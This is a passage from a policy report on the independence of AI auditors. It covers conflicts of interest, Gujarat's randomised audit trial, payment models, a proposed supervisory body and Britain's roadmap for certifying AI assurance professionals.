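In 2015, Gujarat adopted a version of the system across the state. Plants now pay for audits again, but software assigns the auditors and the fee is fixed. The rules also require checks on auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. We can't tell from the trial how well this version works, because it differs from the one the researchers tested.

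#### What carries over to AI

The reasoning about incentives applies to any auditor a client can replace. For hiring tools, a regulator could copy much of the Gujarat system, since many vendors sell similar products. It could assign auditors at random, fix the fee and have a second firm repeat one audit in five. Repeating a bias test can be easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a plant's emissions may change within days, while a second auditor can run the same version of a tool on the same 2,000 applications.

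Paying auditors for matching a checker's results works only if both use the same method. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges that checked them measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same procedures. AI testers often have no such agreement. If the pay of the Singaporean and South Korean institutes had depended on matching each other's results, one could have lost money over the agent they disagreed about without being dishonest. Auditors might also protect their income by copying the checker's methods, including its mistakes. If the checker used a judge model that missed certain harmful answers, auditors would have a reason to use the same model.

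Gujarat also had legal pollution limits and a regulator willing to punish plants that broke them, whereas New York's bias audit law has no pass mark. More accurate audits in New York would give applicants better information, but vendors might have less reason to improve their tools than Gujarat's plants had to cut pollution.

Auditors are harder to assign at random to the largest AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified to do much the same job. An audit of a leading developer may need specialists in biology, cyber security and the inner workings of models, and few organisations have them. An assigned auditor also needs the developer's help to see its models and records, and the developer can be slow to answer questions even if it cannot dismiss the auditor.

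### Who counts as independent?

Most current proposals set rules for who may be an auditor but let the developer choose among those eligible. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, complains in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House accord, by contrast, calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

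Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, outside quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman would benefit from rules like these, because it is already accredited and newer competitors may not be. Desai's complaint is still reasonable, because under the accord as she describes it, a company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work.

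The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has proposed a stricter definition. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for the following:

- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant business with them.
- No payment or other reward depends on the findings.
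- The evaluator controls what it writes and discloses its conflicts of interest, methods and access.

These conditions would rule out the most obvious conflicts. But a developer could still choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency, pay it a fixed fee and decide whether to hire it again.

The forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts such as financial dependence on a client. In the blog post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has serious gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also says the standard is weak on family ties and friendships, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator assesses his sister's company, and she offers him a job at four times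 his salary during the work.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited, which would address the conflict of interest that a job offer creates. They also recommend one for people moving from AI companies into auditing, and would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit. But they accept that strict rules could exclude too many experts, so a recent employee might still work on a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

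Limits on how much an auditor earns from one client are difficult to apply in AI. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can count as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17% of its fees from each if they all paid the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher in AI, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

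Defining independence too strictly also carries a risk. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models expects outside evaluations only to the extent that developers can find qualified evaluators. If hardly anyone qualified, developers could go without outside evaluations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on what to require of evaluators.

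Disclosing who pays an auditor takes little effort and lets readers look for signs of bias, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An employer who learns that a vendor provides 40% of an auditor's income still doesn't know whether to trust a reported impact ratio of 0.92 or assume the true figure is 0.80.

#### Rotation

Requiring companies to change auditors regularly stops an auditor from relying on one client indefinitely and gives a new auditor the chance to find what the last one missed. However, under Gujarat's old system, false reports were common even though audit firms could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. If clients choose the replacement, auditors with a reputation for leniency can keep finding work, so rotation is more promising if someone other than the client chooses.

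### Changing who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they assess. Each one creates a different conflict.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A pool run by a regulator | The company can't reward leniency with more work | Auditors may try to please whoever runs the pool |
| An insurer | It loses money if the auditor misses a costly fault | It has little reason to care about harms it doesn't cover |
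| Business customers | They suffer if the product fails | Each may wait for another customer to pay |
| The whole industry, through a levy | No single company controls the money | The industry may prefer lenient auditors for all its members |

A levy could fund audits without costing companies much. If the leading developers had combined revenue of $20 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $20 million, enough for up to 20 audits at the second of the four AI Assurance Levels.

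Shared funding could also help small assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a single organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. This would separate evaluators from AI companies but make them dependent on the clearinghouse, which could end an evaluator's business by withdrawing its accreditation and funding.

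Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI agent insurer AIUC, think payment by insurers deserves particular attention because insurers want to measure risk accurately. But if a policy pays out at most £5 million and a failure could cause £50 million of harm, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other £45 million. It may also keep the audit secret to avoid helping its competitors, so other buyers learn nothing from it.

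Evidence on these payment models is scarce, and the Gujarat trial is one of the few direct tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore don't recommend a particular one, but want urgent research and some progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The White House accord instead extends the usual arrangement, in which each company will hire its own auditor.

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. A vendor has little influence over the result if it pays a fixed fee to an auditor it didn't choose, but it would have plenty of influence if a fund reimbursed it for any auditor it picked.

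### An auditor of auditors

Another option is to let companies keep choosing and paying their auditors but make it riskier for auditors to be lenient. The United States did this for financial audits after the Enron scandal, when a 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them.

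Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would write standards, subject to government approval, and accredit auditors that met them. It would inspect their work and could fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Because it would be outside the civil service, it could pay salaries high enough to compete for AI experts.

A supervisor can check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion. In the earlier example, the auditor had a 2% chance of exposure and gained £40,000 from leniency. If the supervisor repeated one audit in five and always recognised a false report, the expected cost of leniency would rise from £10,000 to at least £100,000, and the auditor would do better to report honestly and lose the client.

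The repeat audits are essential. Gujarat's regulator could already ban auditors who filed false reports, but the threat had little effect while hardly anyone checked the reports. Repeat audits would also help honest auditors, because buyers could use the published results to recognise good work. The results would also show how often two competent auditors disagree.

Until governments create such a body, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to fund public reports on the quality of audits. This would be quicker, but AI companies would then help pay for the supervision of their own auditors.

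#### Cost, capture and a shortage of people

Repeating one audit in five adds about 20% to the total cost if a repeat costs as much as the original, or an average of £4,000 for each £20,000 bias audit. The supervisor could save money by rerunning only the main calculations, or by checking more often where a mistake would do the most harm. Desai also warns that small developers may be unable to afford assurance designed for the largest companies.

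A supervisor can also come to serve the industry it oversees, a problem known as capture. The supervisor needs people who understand AI, and many of them have worked for AI companies or hope to. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the supervisor take money from several sources, give people from outside the AI and auditing industries significant representation on its board, and let several governments appoint and remove board members. Involving several governments should make it harder for any one of them to control the body, though it could also slow decisions. Brundage and colleagues have an interest too, since many of them work for organisations that evaluate AI. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, helped to found the AI Evaluator Forum.

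The shortage of people may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations had a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of leading models. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 employees. A new supervisor would have to recruit from the same small group, so it could reduce the number of auditors at first.

Brundage and his co-authors hope to find more auditors in universities and to give people without accreditation limited roles in audits. They also want some legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, because a small firm might avoid auditing the most dangerous systems if a large AI company could sue it. Too much protection would weaken auditors' incentive to be careful and could leave nobody liable for harm that an auditor should have prevented.

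#### When the rules themselves are poor

A supervisor can make auditors follow the rules, but the rules may cover the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public, overlook the most important causes of risk, or overlook the harms that affect people most. An effective system would have to avoid all three failures, and independent auditors alone can't ensure that.

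The centre cites New York's law as an example of rules that were probably too narrow to change what employers do. An inspector there could confirm that an auditor had calculated every impact ratio correctly, even if the employer used a different cut-off from the one in the audit. The supervisor would need the power to change the standards as well as enforce them.

### Britain's plan to certify auditors

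Britain has started with auditors' skills instead of their pay. DSIT's 2025 roadmap considered three ways to improve the quality of assurance.

| Route | What somebody would check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | An individual's knowledge, experience and conduct | There is no agreed list of skills or clear training route |
| Certify processes | A method, such as the way a firm carries out bias audits | Methods and standards are new and still changing |
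| Accredit firms | Whether an organisation is competent and impartial | Firms offer such different services that it is hard to write common requirements |

DSIT chose to certify people first because it thought the market was too immature to benefit fully from the other two routes. Assurance firms often combine several methods to suit one client, so certifying each method would be complicated. A qualified person can adapt as methods change. Firms were also struggling to recruit people with the right mix of technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and a recognised qualification could attract more of them.

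The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cyber security. DSIT suggested starting with AI auditors because auditing is more mature than the rest of the market. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that firms mostly trained auditors themselves. Available courses were often expensive or not practical enough.

There is a good case for professionalising AI assurance if poor audits come mainly from a lack of skill. *Going pro* (2025), an Ada Lovelace Institute report on whether to do so, describes current efforts as fragmented and largely ad hoc. An auditor who doesn't know to check a judge model against human markers will make mistakes, however honest they are.

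Qualifications don't change who hires the auditor. Gujarat's audit teams had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified them every two years. They still filed false reports when the plants they audited chose and paid them. Qualified auditors can also use different methods, so two certified auditors might reach different results for the same tool.

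Professional registration could give auditors a strong reason to refuse a client's request to soften a report, if the professional body investigated complaints and expelled members who broke its rules, because an expelled auditor might lose their career. DSIT thought it could be too early to create a regulated body of this kind. Its first step was a voluntary code of ethics.

#### What happened in 2026

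The UK government launched a consortium on 9 June 2026 to develop the AI assurance profession, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS, a professional body for IT workers, chairs it. BCS had already called for the registration of AI assurance professionals and offers a certificate in building AI ethically, so it could gain members and customers from the consortium's work. techUK leads the group that represents industry.

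In its first year, the consortium is due to write the code of ethics, describe the skills that different assurance jobs need, and map the information that auditors need from their clients. All three tasks were still under way in late September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting about the roadmap's progress. A professional certificate could follow.

The information map could make audits more comparable sooner than the certificate. If every auditor asked for the same test records, a buyer could see which vendors had refused to supply them. This would work only if firms chose to follow the map or the government found a way to require it.

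Britain has also opened a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards. The centre aims to make AI assurance more scientifically rigorous and to help firms bring reliable tools to market sooner. If it developed agreed test methods, a second auditor could repeat an audit and meaningfully compare the results, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

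The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund seems to have progressed more slowly. DSIT planned to open the first round in spring 2026, but in September techUK's programme still included a question about what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The money is for developing new ways to assess highly capable AI, so it won't make auditors less dependent on their clients.

DSIT published the roadmap under Keir Starmer's government, which has since left office. techUK still treated the roadmap as current policy in late September, but it is unclear whether the new government will create a professional certificate. None of the roadmap's planned actions would stop vendors from choosing and paying their own auditors.
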